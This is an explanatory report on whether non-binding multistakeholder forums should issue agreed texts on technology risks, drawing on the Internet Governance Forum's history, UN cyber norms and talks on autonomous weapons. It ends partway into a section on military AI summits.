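# Should non-binding multistakeholder forums produce agreed texts on the risks of emerging technology?

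## What do these forums do, and what texts can they issue?

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society (such as campaign groups and charities) meet regularly to discuss the risks of new technologies, such as the internet, cyber weapons, autonomous weapons, gene editing and artificial intelligence. A multistakeholder forum is a standing or recurring meeting in which all four groups take part and which cannot bind anyone. The best-known example is the Internet Governance Forum, which the United Nations has convened every year since 2006. In an intergovernmental body, such as the UN General Assembly, only states make decisions, even if others may speak.

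Anyone who organises such a meeting has to decide whether it should end with a document that participants accept as their own or only a record of what they said. Switzerland faces that decision for the summit it will host on 21 and 22 June 2027, the next in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In May 2026 Swiss officials told an online workshop that the format and scope were still open. The workshop's participants wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Contributors to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which draws on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, mostly wanted toolkits, audit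 templates and pilot projects, and not declarations alone. A host can publish an audit template without anyone's consent, but it can't fill a register of commitments until somebody has made one.

### Three questions that people run together

Who takes part in a forum, whether they negotiate the wording of a text, and whether that text is legally binding are separate questions. Despite what the terms usually suggest, a text negotiated by governments need not be a treaty, and a multistakeholder forum need not be limited to discussion.

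Who takes part in a forum does not determine whether its texts are legally binding. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, employers and workers vote alongside governments. In June 2026 its annual conference adopted a treaty on gig work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers, among other things, the use of algorithms to manage workers. More than 5,700 delegates from governments and from employers' and workers' organisations attended, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the treaty the first to set binding global standards for such work, though like any treaty it binds only the states that ratify it.

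Texts that states negotiate closely can also be non-binding. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for students who stage mock assemblies, member states spend hours on every word of a draft General Assembly resolution, but the resolution they adopt is a recommendation. The Assembly can change the UN's own institutions, but it cannot oblige a state to regulate an AI company. For example, it used its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) to create a scientific panel on AI and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual multistakeholder meeting.

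People who don't represent states also bargain over texts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no members and no national delegations. Anyone may join a working group, and no law obliges anyone to use the resulting standards. Participants still fight over drafts. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, reports that people increasingly come away from working groups thinking they have produced "horrible compromises".

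An agreed text is a document whose content participants have accepted as their own, by consensus, signature or endorsement. A negotiated text is an agreed text whose wording the participants bargained over before accepting it. If a host drafts a pledge alone and participants then sign it, the pledge is an agreed text but not a negotiated one.

A meeting may also produce a text that only some participants accept. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, heads of government signed a declaration, while AI companies made their promises in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the governments' texts, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders only "note" the companies' promises.

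### When a text is non-binding

A non-binding text creates no legal obligation, but a text's title does not determine whether it is binding. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such texts. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the definition the Commission's drafting committee had reached: a written agreement between states, international organisations or both that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law.

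Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause declaring it non-binding is normally enough to show that they did not intend to be bound, unless other provisions contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh the whole document and the circumstances of its adoption, case by case. In 2017, for example, the International Court of Justice held that a document Kenya and Somalia had called a memorandum of understanding was a binding treaty. The committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition, so the definition does not cover a safety pledge by an AI company.

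Non-binding texts meant to guide conduct are usually called soft law, and they may later shape binding rules. In a first report published by the United Nations, the Commission's special rapporteur warned against assuming that non-binding agreements have no legal effect. Members of the drafting committee gave the example of a non-binding agreement between states, which can count as evidence of how to interpret an earlier treaty. Government lawyers therefore have reason to read even non-binding declarations closely.

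### From no record to a treaty

Between silence and a treaty lie at least six other outputs. The table sets them out in order of the commitment they express.

| Output | Who writes it | Who must accept it | What dissent does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Nobody | Nobody | Leaves no public trace |
| Transcript | A clerk, or speech-recognition software | Nobody | Appears in the dissenter's own words |
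| Chair's summary | The chair | The chair alone | The chair chooses whether and how to mention it |
| Organisers' statement | The hosts | The hosts alone | Critics can publish a reply; the text stands |
| Pledge open to signature | Usually the host, with or without bargaining beforehand | Each signatory, for itself | Dissenters stay off the list; the text stands for the rest |
| Consensus declaration | Participants, usually from a chair's draft | Every participant, at least by staying silent | One formal objection can block it, or force weaker wording |
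| General Assembly resolution | Member states | All states by silence, or a majority in a vote | One state can force a vote but cannot stop the majority; states can also put reservations on record |
| Treaty | States, joined at the ILO by employers and workers | The conference that adopts it, then each state that ratifies | A state that stays out has no obligations; if the conference requires consensus, an objector can prevent adoption |

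Some outputs do not need participants' agreement, and these differ mainly in who controls the account of the meeting. The Chatham House Rule allows people to repeat what they heard at a meeting but not to reveal who said it. The Swiss roundtable was held under that rule, and its hosts then published findings and recommendations in their own name, so the result is an organisers' statement. The United Nations posts machine-generated transcripts of UN Global Dialogue sessions, with a warning that they are not official records.

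A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that the chair issues on their own authority, without participants' approval. The phrasing usually shows this. In the summary of the first Global Dialogue, which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, "the Co-Chairs" "observed" four areas of emerging convergence. More than 3,000 people took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but the two co-chairs, both ambassadors, are responsible for the wording. Titles are a less reliable guide. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) open their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* by calling it a summary.

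A pledge open to signature is judged by how many sign it. India's government delayed the closing statement of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 by a day to collect more signatures, and ended with 86 countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). They included the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement in Paris. The Paris statement was still released, but without an important signatory.

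A refusal can do far more damage under consensus, where a text is adopted only if no participant formally objects, so any participant can block it. Participants don't all have to like the text, and states that let a UN General Assembly resolution through can still explain their reservations. The United Nations says roughly 80 percent of the Assembly's resolutions are adopted by consensus. According to InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer decides whether consensus exists, based on the views delegates have expressed and a subjective sense of the meeting.

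How much the power to block matters depends on the rules and on who attends. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at the end of a UN conference whose rules required consensus. Some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but they lost, according to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* Within days, supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

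By contrast, the G20, a group of major economies, adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025. The United States boycotted the summit and told the South African hosts to issue nothing more than a "chair's statement", according to OPB's *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence* (2025). The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, explains that a chair's statement would only have described what members had and had not agreed. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced consensus at the opening session, although G20 leaders normally adopt their declaration at the end, as Sasipornkarn (2025) notes in *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott*. Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reports that every member except the United States and Argentina supported the declaration.

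Three objectors stopped a treaty at one conference, while two failed to stop a declaration at another, which the more powerful of the two did not attend. The US and South African governments evidently both thought the declaration's title was worth contesting, though the text would have been non-binding under either one. The cases also show that a stronger commitment need not be easier to block. A lone objector can most easily block a consensus declaration, because a resolution can go to a vote and a pledge can go ahead without the objector's signature.

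The IETF can proceed despite a lone objector through rough consensus, which is a finding by the chairs that the group has considered the objections and that support is broad, though not unanimous. In Resnick's example, one engineer argues for protocol Y because it is cleaner than protocol X. The others agree that it is cleaner, but they already have a lot of code that resembles X, and they fear that an untested design will not work with other systems. The chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the engineer still objects, but must explain the decision to the engineer, who can appeal.

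In Resnick's view, rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, so a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to it. Resnick also rejects agreement reached because objectors gave up from exhaustion, or because two people agreed to drop their objections to each other's proposals, since the problems they raised remain. Diplomats finish many declarations in these ways. It is doubtful that they could adopt the engineers' method, because it depends on a chair with the technical knowledge to judge an objection and on a shared idea of what the finished product has to do. People at a meeting on the risks of a technology often disagree about the aim itself.

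### Why emerging technology makes the choice harder

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses "advanced AI" for nearly the same thing, but includes specialised systems that are as capable as the leading ones. Under either definition, the systems covered change over time, so a text about frontier AI will apply to different systems in a year even if its wording stays the same.

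That is one reason why choosing an output is harder for an emerging technology than for a settled one. Another is that the facts are still uncertain when drafting starts. In the Australian Government's copy of the Seoul statement, the ministers who signed it wrote in one sentence that they needed more data on the risks of highly capable AI agents and that preventing the misuse of such systems was a necessity. Companies hold much of the missing knowledge. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) observe that a small number of technology firms control the vast majority of frontier capabilities, data and computing power. States that negotiate alone may therefore bargain over systems they know mostly from the developers' accounts, but if they invite the developers to help draft, they involve parties with a direct interest in the wording. Camelli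 and de Mooij add that frontier models change faster than governments' oversight of them. A chair can issue a new summary after every meeting, but revising a negotiated text means renegotiating it with everyone who agreed to it. The Geneva summit comes sixteen months after the New Delhi statement, and by then the statement's signatories will be dealing with AI systems that did not exist when they signed.

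## Why does the Internet Governance Forum negotiate no text?

The Internet Governance Forum has never asked its participants to agree on a document, although its founding mandate does not forbid one. Governments wrote the mandate in November 2005, at the end of a dispute over who should control the internet's address system. They made the forum non-binding but allowed it to make recommendations. Supporters and opponents of agreed texts have cited different paragraphs of the mandate ever since.

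### The bargain at Tunis

The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit, met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Its hardest subject was ICANN, the private body in California that coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, which then answered to the US government. The Internet Governance Project, a research group associated with the scholar Milton Mueller, later reduced the conflict to whether private bodies or states should govern the internet and whether the United States should keep its special position.

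In July 2005, a UN working group proposed four models of oversight in a report that the World Summit on the Information Society (2005) circulated as a conference document. One model needed no new oversight body, while another would have given the US Commerce Department's functions to a council of governments anchored in the UN. Whichever model was chosen, the group also wanted a forum where governments, companies and civil society could talk on an equal footing. The forum would identify emerging issues, bring them to the appropriate bodies "and make recommendations". The report placed no further condition on making those recommendations.

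The WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group* (2005) records that the African Group wanted a body that would give policy advice as well as host discussion. The Arab Group backed the forum but thought it too weak to deal with public policy and supervision.

Most business and technical organisations were wary or hostile, for conflicting reasons. The Information Technology Association of America expected the forum to be a "debating society" that would draw people away from useful work. CENTR, the council of European national domain registries, feared that people would come to see the forum as "The Internet Government". The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation close to the engineers who write internet standards, saw no benefit in a new forum linked to the UN. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, could accept a forum that exchanged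 best practice and made no binding recommendations.

The wording that eventually satisfied both sides appears in a paper that Argentina (2005) submitted on 30 September. The paper proposed a forum that would be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" and would exchange information, identify issues and "make known its findings". The final text kept the three adjectives but omitted the phrase about findings.

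By 15 November, the day before the Tunis summit opened, delegates still could not agree on oversight. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Chair's Paper (Section Five)* (2005) has four alternative versions of one paragraph on the subject. But the delegates had nearly settled the forum's mandate, and had put "where appropriate" before "make recommendations".

The deal reached that evening left ICANN and the US role unchanged. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the chair closed the talks by 10 pm and received a standing ovation. The critics got the forum and a separate process called "enhanced cooperation", meant to give governments an equal say in internet public policy. Inter Press Service called the outcome a setback for the alliance of civil society and developing countries. EDRi's *Agreement on internet governance issue* (2005) reports that the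 United States and the European Union both claimed victory.

Later argument about the forum mostly ignores one part of this bargain, which is that the World Summit on the Information Society, in its Tunis Agenda, gave the job of developing "globally-applicable principles" on internet policy to enhanced cooperation and not to the forum. States that wanted a negotiated text could therefore, in principle, seek one elsewhere, but very little came of it. A UN working group on enhanced cooperation met from 2016 to 2018 without any substantive result, according to the Internet Governance Project.

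### Twelve tasks and no procedure

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda asks the UN Secretary-General to convene the forum and gives it twelve tasks. Most involve discussion or record-keeping, such as discussing policy issues, sharing best practices and publishing proceedings. But the forum is also supposed to advise on making internet access cheaper in the developing world, assess whether internet bodies live up to the summit's principles, and help find solutions to misuse of the internet. Under paragraph 72(g), it should identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public, "and, where appropriate, make recommendations".

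Under paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution and takes no part in the internet's technical or day-to-day operations. The paragraph also calls the forum "non-binding" and "neutral". "Non-binding" doesn't rule out recommendations, since these bind nobody even when the General Assembly makes them, but people often cite the word as if it did. "Neutral" is harder to reconcile with paragraph 72(g), which lets the forum make recommendations where appropriate, because a recommendation on a disputed question has to favour somebody.

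The larger, practical obstacle is that paragraphs 72 to 78 don't establish who would make a recommendation, how they would make it, or who would judge when one is "appropriate". The forum has no members, and its mandate provides for no vote, no consensus rule and no officer with the authority to declare that participants agree.

It is also unclear whose objections would count. Paragraph 73 describes the forum as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". The draft of 15 November provided for all groups to participate "on an equal footing", but negotiators removed the phrase from the final text on the forum. It remains in paragraph 69, where it applies only to governments.

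The Internet Governance Project read paragraph 72(g) more narrowly. After the forum's third meeting, in Hyderabad, it wrote that the mandate permitted recommendations only on "emerging issues". On that reading, the forum could make recommendations about a new technology but not about ICANN, the subject of the old dispute that had led to the forum's creation.

### Who wanted recommendations and who did not

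The two sides were already citing different parts of the mandate in February 2007, when participants met in Geneva to take stock of the first forum (Ermert, 2007, *Internet Governance Forum*). The EU presidency cited paragraph 77. The head of Brazil's delegation pointed out that paragraph 72 mentions recommendations, asked for at least a written concluding statement, and warned that people would lose interest unless the forum had a more formal role.

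Nitin Desai, the forum's chair, argued that a body without members could not take formal decisions or votes. On intellectual property, for example, the forum could look for common ground, but any resolution would have to come from the responsible UN agency. Several civil society and government delegates disagreed and suggested that the forum use rough consensus or issue "messages from the IGF". US business and many Western governments warned against letting the forum expand beyond its original purpose.

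Business and technical organisations soon became the forum's strongest defenders. The Internet Society had opposed creating the forum in 2005, but in 2010 it joined the International Chamber of Commerce in praising it as one of the summit's most successful results (International Chamber of Commerce, *United Nations General Assembly, 21 October 2010, New York*, 2010). The first merit they listed was that the forum "does not negotiate decisions", which they believed made free exchange possible.

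The US Council for International Business held much the same position in 2014. NETmundial, a separate meeting in Brazil, had produced negotiated principles that year, and some groups wanted to remake the forum on that model. The business community replied that the forum covered dozens of issues and was not suited to a single negotiated outcome, though it might issue best practices.

Business groups defended this position mainly as a way to keep discussion frank. In its 2012 commentary, the Internet Governance Project attributed another motive to them and to the US government, both of which suggested that agreed recommendations would be a first step towards a UN takeover of the internet. The Project called that absurd because the forum would still have no binding authority. But non-binding texts can shape later rules, so a company that was content with the existing arrangements had some reason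 to prevent a first recommendation. Still, the Project was right that a recommendation is a long way from control of the address system, and nobody had shown how the forum would get from one to the other.

Developing countries had the opposite complaint. In 2011 several of them proposed a UN committee on internet policy that would have given states more control. The Project read this as a sign that they had lost confidence in the forum. Some civil society groups did not want more state control but were just as frustrated, because they considered discussion that never aimed at a recommendation a charade.

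In *Appraising the Success of the Internet Governance Forum* (2008), Jeremy Malcolm accepts that discussion has value in itself. But he argues that the forum's mandate also requires progress on the issues discussed, including through recommendations, and that the forum has neither the structure nor the procedures to achieve this.

Under the proposed remedy, small groups with a moderator would first deliberate on an issue, in person and online. The forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, the committee that plans its meetings, would then assess whether a consensus had emerged and, in appropriate cases, express it as a recommendation. This resembles the way working group chairs at the Internet Engineering Task Force declare rough consensus, and it would have filled the gap that Desai pointed to. Another proposal to fill that gap, posted on the Internet Governance Forum's own website, calls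 for deliberative sessions. According to this proposal, voting could not make a recommendation legitimate because no defined electorate exists, and leaving the decision to one group of stakeholders would not work either.

Malcolm's scheme depends heavily on the advisory group, whose members the Secretary-General appoints. In 2012 the Internet Governance Project described them as "courtiers" who neither represented stakeholders nor answered to them. A committee chosen this way can plan a conference without much trouble, but it would have far more difficulty announcing what companies, campaigners and governments had jointly concluded.

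The forum had no procedure for adopting a text, so it continued to adopt none, and opponents of recommendations did not have to rebut Malcolm's argument. Those who wanted a text first had to get a procedure created, and in 2011 they had a chance to do so.

### Mapping disagreement instead of settling it

When the General Assembly extended the forum's mandate in 2010, it also called for improvements. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up a working group that began with 21 states and 20 invited participants, five each from business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and intergovernmental organisations. Two meetings in early 2011 ended without recommendations because member states' views differed too much, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum*. Three more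 meetings followed under a new chair, Peter Major of Hungary.

The group negotiated its proposals for reforming the forum, although the forum itself negotiated no text. Its working document, attached to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Chairman's summary of the meeting* (2012), has square brackets around every proposal without consensus. In January 2012 these included a proposal that the forum's secretariat should "remain independent". Two civil society members could take part only remotely, because there was no money for their travel.

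Portugal proposed that the organisers of each annual meeting set policy questions in advance. Rapporteurs would then report the results as "concrete messages", giving either an agreed answer or the different views, along with the range of policy options. Anriette Esterhuysen, then head of the Association for Progressive Communications, suggested a similar report for each main session, listing points of convergence, points of divergence and points that needed more work. The advisory group and the secretariat would pass these reports to policymaking institutions.

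The final recommendation kept the policy questions and called for messages that "map out converging and diverging opinions". In its section on outcomes, the group dropped Portugal's rapporteurs and policy options and did not specify who should write the messages. ECOSOC endorsed the report in July 2012. The Internet Governance Project harshly criticized much of the report but called this recommendation a true improvement and a middle ground.

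It was a sensible compromise. A message of this kind needs no one's consent, because a participant who disagrees appears in it as a diverging opinion. Opponents of recommendations lost nothing by accepting it, and supporters got a document that a minister could read in ten minutes. But it left the difficult judgments to whoever maps the views, who has to decide which ones are significant, which differences are only verbal, and whether three objections in a room of two hundred people amount to a divergence.

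In recent years, the organisers of each session have sent their main takeaways to the forum's secretariat, which edits them into draft messages and invites comments from anyone before publishing the final version. Participants never adopt these messages, so they resemble the chair's summary. Relying on organisers spreads the work, but they are probably less likely than others to report that their own session ended in deadlock.

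The forum also has best practice forums, which work between the annual meetings. Volunteers spend several months collecting experience online about a subject such as cyber security. A coordinator or consultant then drafts a report, which others can comment on. The format suits questions on which practitioners already agree about the aim. After the Hyderabad meeting, experts on internet access complained that there was nothing new left to discuss and that progress required participants to agree on action. The Internet Governance Project summed up their wish as decisions "at" the forum instead of decisions "of" the forum, meaning that participants would commit themselves without speaking for everyone else.

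Groups called dynamic coalitions had started doing this earlier. Ermert reports that by February 2007 a coalition on privacy had 50 members and sponsors including the French and British governments, Microsoft and Cisco. Another coalition wanted to coordinate its members' work at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where governments do negotiate.

It is hard to find anyone who has acted on these documents. The clearest official acknowledgement came from the UN in 2025, when states reviewing the World Summit listed the outcomes of that year's forum in Norway among the materials they were building on, according to IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS 20*. This shows that diplomats knew the outcomes existed, but not that any message from Norway changed the text of the review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sees the weakness as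 structural because the forum offers no clear way for its discussions to shape governments' laws, companies' policies or engineers' designs.

### The 2025 review

The forum's original mandate was temporary, and the UN renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The next renewal was due in 2025. By then many participants wanted better outputs, but few were willing to reconsider whether the forum should negotiate text.

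*Stakeholder Positions on IGF in WSIS20* (2025), by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, lists the European Union among those asking for clearer outputs from the forum. Switzerland and Australia proposed a new name that would reflect the forum's wider work without changing its non-prescriptive nature. Global Partners Digital also wanted clearer outputs, but it found that few participants had worked out how to reconcile them with a forum meant for discussion. Nearly twenty years after the forum began, the organisation called the relationship between its non-binding mandate and its influence on formal processes "conceptually underdeveloped".

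States adopted the result by consensus on 17 December 2025 as resolution A/RES/80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. Paragraph 99 makes the forum permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. This also changed the forum's status. In 2012 the same department had taken the view that the forum was not, strictly speaking, a UN body and could not draw on the regular UN budget without a resolution.

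The later dispute was about the role of governments. According to the Internet Governance Project, some states in the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had wanted a separate, governments-only forum. Other states resisted, and the argument moved to what governments might do inside the existing forum.

The wording on dialogue changed within a week. In the 11 December draft (United Nations, 2025), the forum would consider "a segment" for dialogue between governments and other groups. In the next UN General Assembly draft, two days later, it would work on establishing a segment for dialogue "amongst governments", open to everyone else. The adopted text drops the word "segment" and says the forum is to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

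The word "segment" suggests a fixed part of the programme that belongs to governments, whereas a "dialogue" could last a single afternoon. Diplomats left the wording of this reform, the forum's main one, vague so that they could agree on it. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) concludes that only implementation will show how the dialogue operates and whether it adds anything to the forum's existing track for parliamentarians.

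The Internet Governance Project objects to the whole arrangement. It had wanted to end the World Summit process and make the forum an institution independent of the UN, like ICANN. In its view, the resolution instead makes the forum an official function of the UN bureaucracy. States that want more control can treat this as a step towards the enhanced cooperation they never obtained.

The objection is reasonable, but the Project's own writing contains two replies to it. In 2012 the Project wrote that the UN connection had been the key to engaging governments that were otherwise hostile to the internet's private institutions. An independent forum might have lost those governments. The Project also thinks the dialogue among governments is "not a bad idea", as long as states use it to form positions and then discuss them with everyone else.

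If governments arrive at the open sessions with a position they have already agreed among themselves, companies and campaigners will be responding to something close to a negotiated draft. The resolution does not provide for a negotiated text. In its paragraphs on internet governance, the Assembly refers approvingly to paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda but does not mention the forum's power to make recommendations. The forum therefore still has the permission it was given in 2005 to make recommendations, but it has no procedure for making them.

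### What twenty years without a text produced

Brazil's 2007 warning that participants would drift away appears not to have come true. In 2025 the General Assembly counted more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, covering a majority of UN member states, and no state blocked the decision to make the parent forum permanent. A body can evidently survive for two decades without an agreed text. The opposing fear, that recommendations would lead to a UN takeover, remains untested because the forum never made any.

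The forum's survival is weak evidence of its value, though. In 2012 the Internet Governance Project asked why the forum's defenders never used it for anything important. The United States had given it no role in reviewing ICANN, Western governments did not choose it for a summit on cyber security, and engineers took their problems to their own specialised bodies. The Project has long argued for a different forum, so its judgement is not neutral, but it gave specific examples of powerful participants going elsewhere.

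The dispute over ICANN is the most revealing case because it was the reason for the bargain. The United States gave up its control over the domain name system in 2016, but that decision did not come from the forum. According to the Project, even discussing the subject there had been difficult, and at the 2010 meeting in Vilnius a participant "deliberately stifled" discussion of the US government's contract with ICANN. Years of argument at the forum may still have made US control harder to defend, or helped opposing camps understand each other, but nobody can tell from the forum's records whether they did.

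The forum's influence is hard to trace partly because it produces no text. Wording can be tracked from one document to another. For example, the phrase "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding" appeared in Argentina's paper of September 2005, in the Tunis Agenda seven weeks later, and in a European statement in 2007. Informal conversations leave no such record. A regulator who changes course after hearing an engineer speak may never mention it, and may not remember where the idea came from. The missing evidence therefore supports neither the claim that the forum had no effect nor the claim that it had a large one.

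The 2025 resolution could produce better evidence, because paragraph 100 calls on the forum to report its outcomes to the relevant UN bodies and on those bodies to take them into account. If a UN agency changes a programme because of the forum's messages, it will have a reason to say so in writing.

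## How do forums and negotiating bodies compare on the same technology?

On both cyber attacks by states and the military use of AI, diplomats have negotiated texts in UN bodies, while other meetings have issued documents for governments, and sometimes companies, to endorse. Many of the same governments worked on both kinds of text, so the two can be compared fairly directly. In the cyber case, one phrase from an independent commission later appeared in a declaration, an EU law and two UN reports.

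### How states negotiate a text

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a good example of the usual steps because the UN publishes most of the drafts. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS) consists of government delegations and decides by consensus. It met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

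A negotiation starts from a mandate. In 2023 the treaty's parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that states for and against a treaty could work on the same draft.

The chair then has to give delegates a draft to negotiate. The group's chair, In den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it for two and a half years, as he told the parties in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses square brackets to mark disputed words, including an opening phrase that would limit the description of an autonomous weapon to this one treaty. The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state that gives way on one paragraph can withdraw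 its concession if it loses another.

The next step is the zero draft, the first full version of the document that the meeting is supposed to adopt. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch promised one in March 2026 and wanted it out early enough for consultations between sessions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September, one day before the group's time ran out.

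Between meetings, a chair can also use a silence procedure, circulating a text that counts as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. This avoids a meeting and forces an unhappy government to object openly or let the text through. The procedure can itself cause disputes. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) records a Russian complaint about the silence procedure before the election of a chair in the UN's cyber talks.

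A United Nations transcript of the weapons group's last scheduled day, 4 September, shows how such talks end. The chair read out the group's understanding of paragraph 25, which describes an autonomous weapon. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording about its intended purpose. Türkiye then stated a reservation. It would join the consensus, but it took "must" to reflect only obligations that a state already had, and it did not want the work to become the basis for a treaty.

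The chair then "stopped the clock", a convention that officially keeps a meeting on its final day, and told delegates to return at 7.30 pm. In den Bosch dates the adoption to Friday 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting finished in the early hours of the 5th.

Human Rights Watch reports that in those last days Russia, the United States and others had the group remove references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Belgium had warned delegates in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

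### State conduct in cyberspace

The UN's talks on cyber security began in small expert groups. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) counts six groups of governmental experts, each with 15 to 25 members, that worked one after another from 2004. In 2015 a group of 20, including experts from the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

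The next group, which had 25 members, broke up in June 2017 without a report. Its members could not agree on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, especially whether a state may respond to a cyber attack with force or other countermeasures. Cuba's expert objected publicly that the proposed wording would legitimise military action in cyberspace. The 2015 norms remained in place, but no UN group worked on them for more than a year.

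Other bodies were more productive in that gap. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, engineers and researchers, had started work in February 2017 with Dutch government support. In November it published its own norm, under which states and everyone else should refrain from activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity of the public core" of the internet. The public core is roughly the systems that everything else online depends on: data routing, the domain name and numbering systems, the cryptography that secures them, and the cables. The Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders had proposed the idea in a 2015 report for a council that advises the Dutch government.

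A year later, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the Internet Governance Forum's meeting in Paris. The Forum itself had no means of adopting the text. About 50 governments and several hundred companies and organisations backed it at the start. One of its nine principles repeats the Commission's phrase about the public core nearly word for word. Microsoft, Google and Facebook signed, but the United States did not join until 2021, and Russia and China still have not.

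In April 2019, seventeen months after the Commission published its norm, the European Union put the phrase into binding law by adopting its Cybersecurity Act. Under the Act, the EU's cyber security agency helps governments develop policies to sustain "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet".

The UN took up the idea of the "public core" more slowly and in weaker terms. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies. Russia had proposed an open-ended working group for all member states, and the United States had proposed a new group of 25 experts. The Netherlands asked the working group to include the public core. Both bodies reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so every UN member had now accepted what 20 experts wrote in 2015. In the working group's report, states speak of endeavouring to ensure "the general availability and integrity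 of the Internet". The 25 experts gave the technical infrastructure behind that availability as an example of critical infrastructure that serves several countries.

The negotiated text kept the words about availability and integrity but dropped "public core" and the Commission's plain prohibition. It placed the subject under the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure, which covers only activity that already breaches a state's obligations under international law. The result is clearly weaker than the Commission's norm, but Russia and China accepted it. Neither signed the Paris Call, and both are among the states whose cyber operations most worry the norm's supporters.

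A second open-ended working group ended in July 2025 with consensus on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report in a resolution listed by UNODA. The Mechanism keeps the eleven norms and the rule of consensus, and states still disagree over whether the norms are enough. At its first full session in July 2026, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Procedure has been nearly as contentious. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that delegates left New York in March without agreeing on an agenda, which they settled only in July.

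Companies and researchers have a much smaller part in the Mechanism than they had in the Paris Call. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and a single state could block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of the excluded applicants run or study the networks under discussion. It also notes that the earlier working groups produced their agreed texts largely because their mandates were about to expire. The Mechanism is permanent and has no such deadline, only a review conference every five years.

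### Autonomous weapons and military AI

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. By 2023 they had agreed on little beyond eleven non-binding guiding principles, adopted in 2019. The Netherlands and South Korea then started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These cover much more than autonomous weapons, including logistics, intelligence and software that advises commanders.

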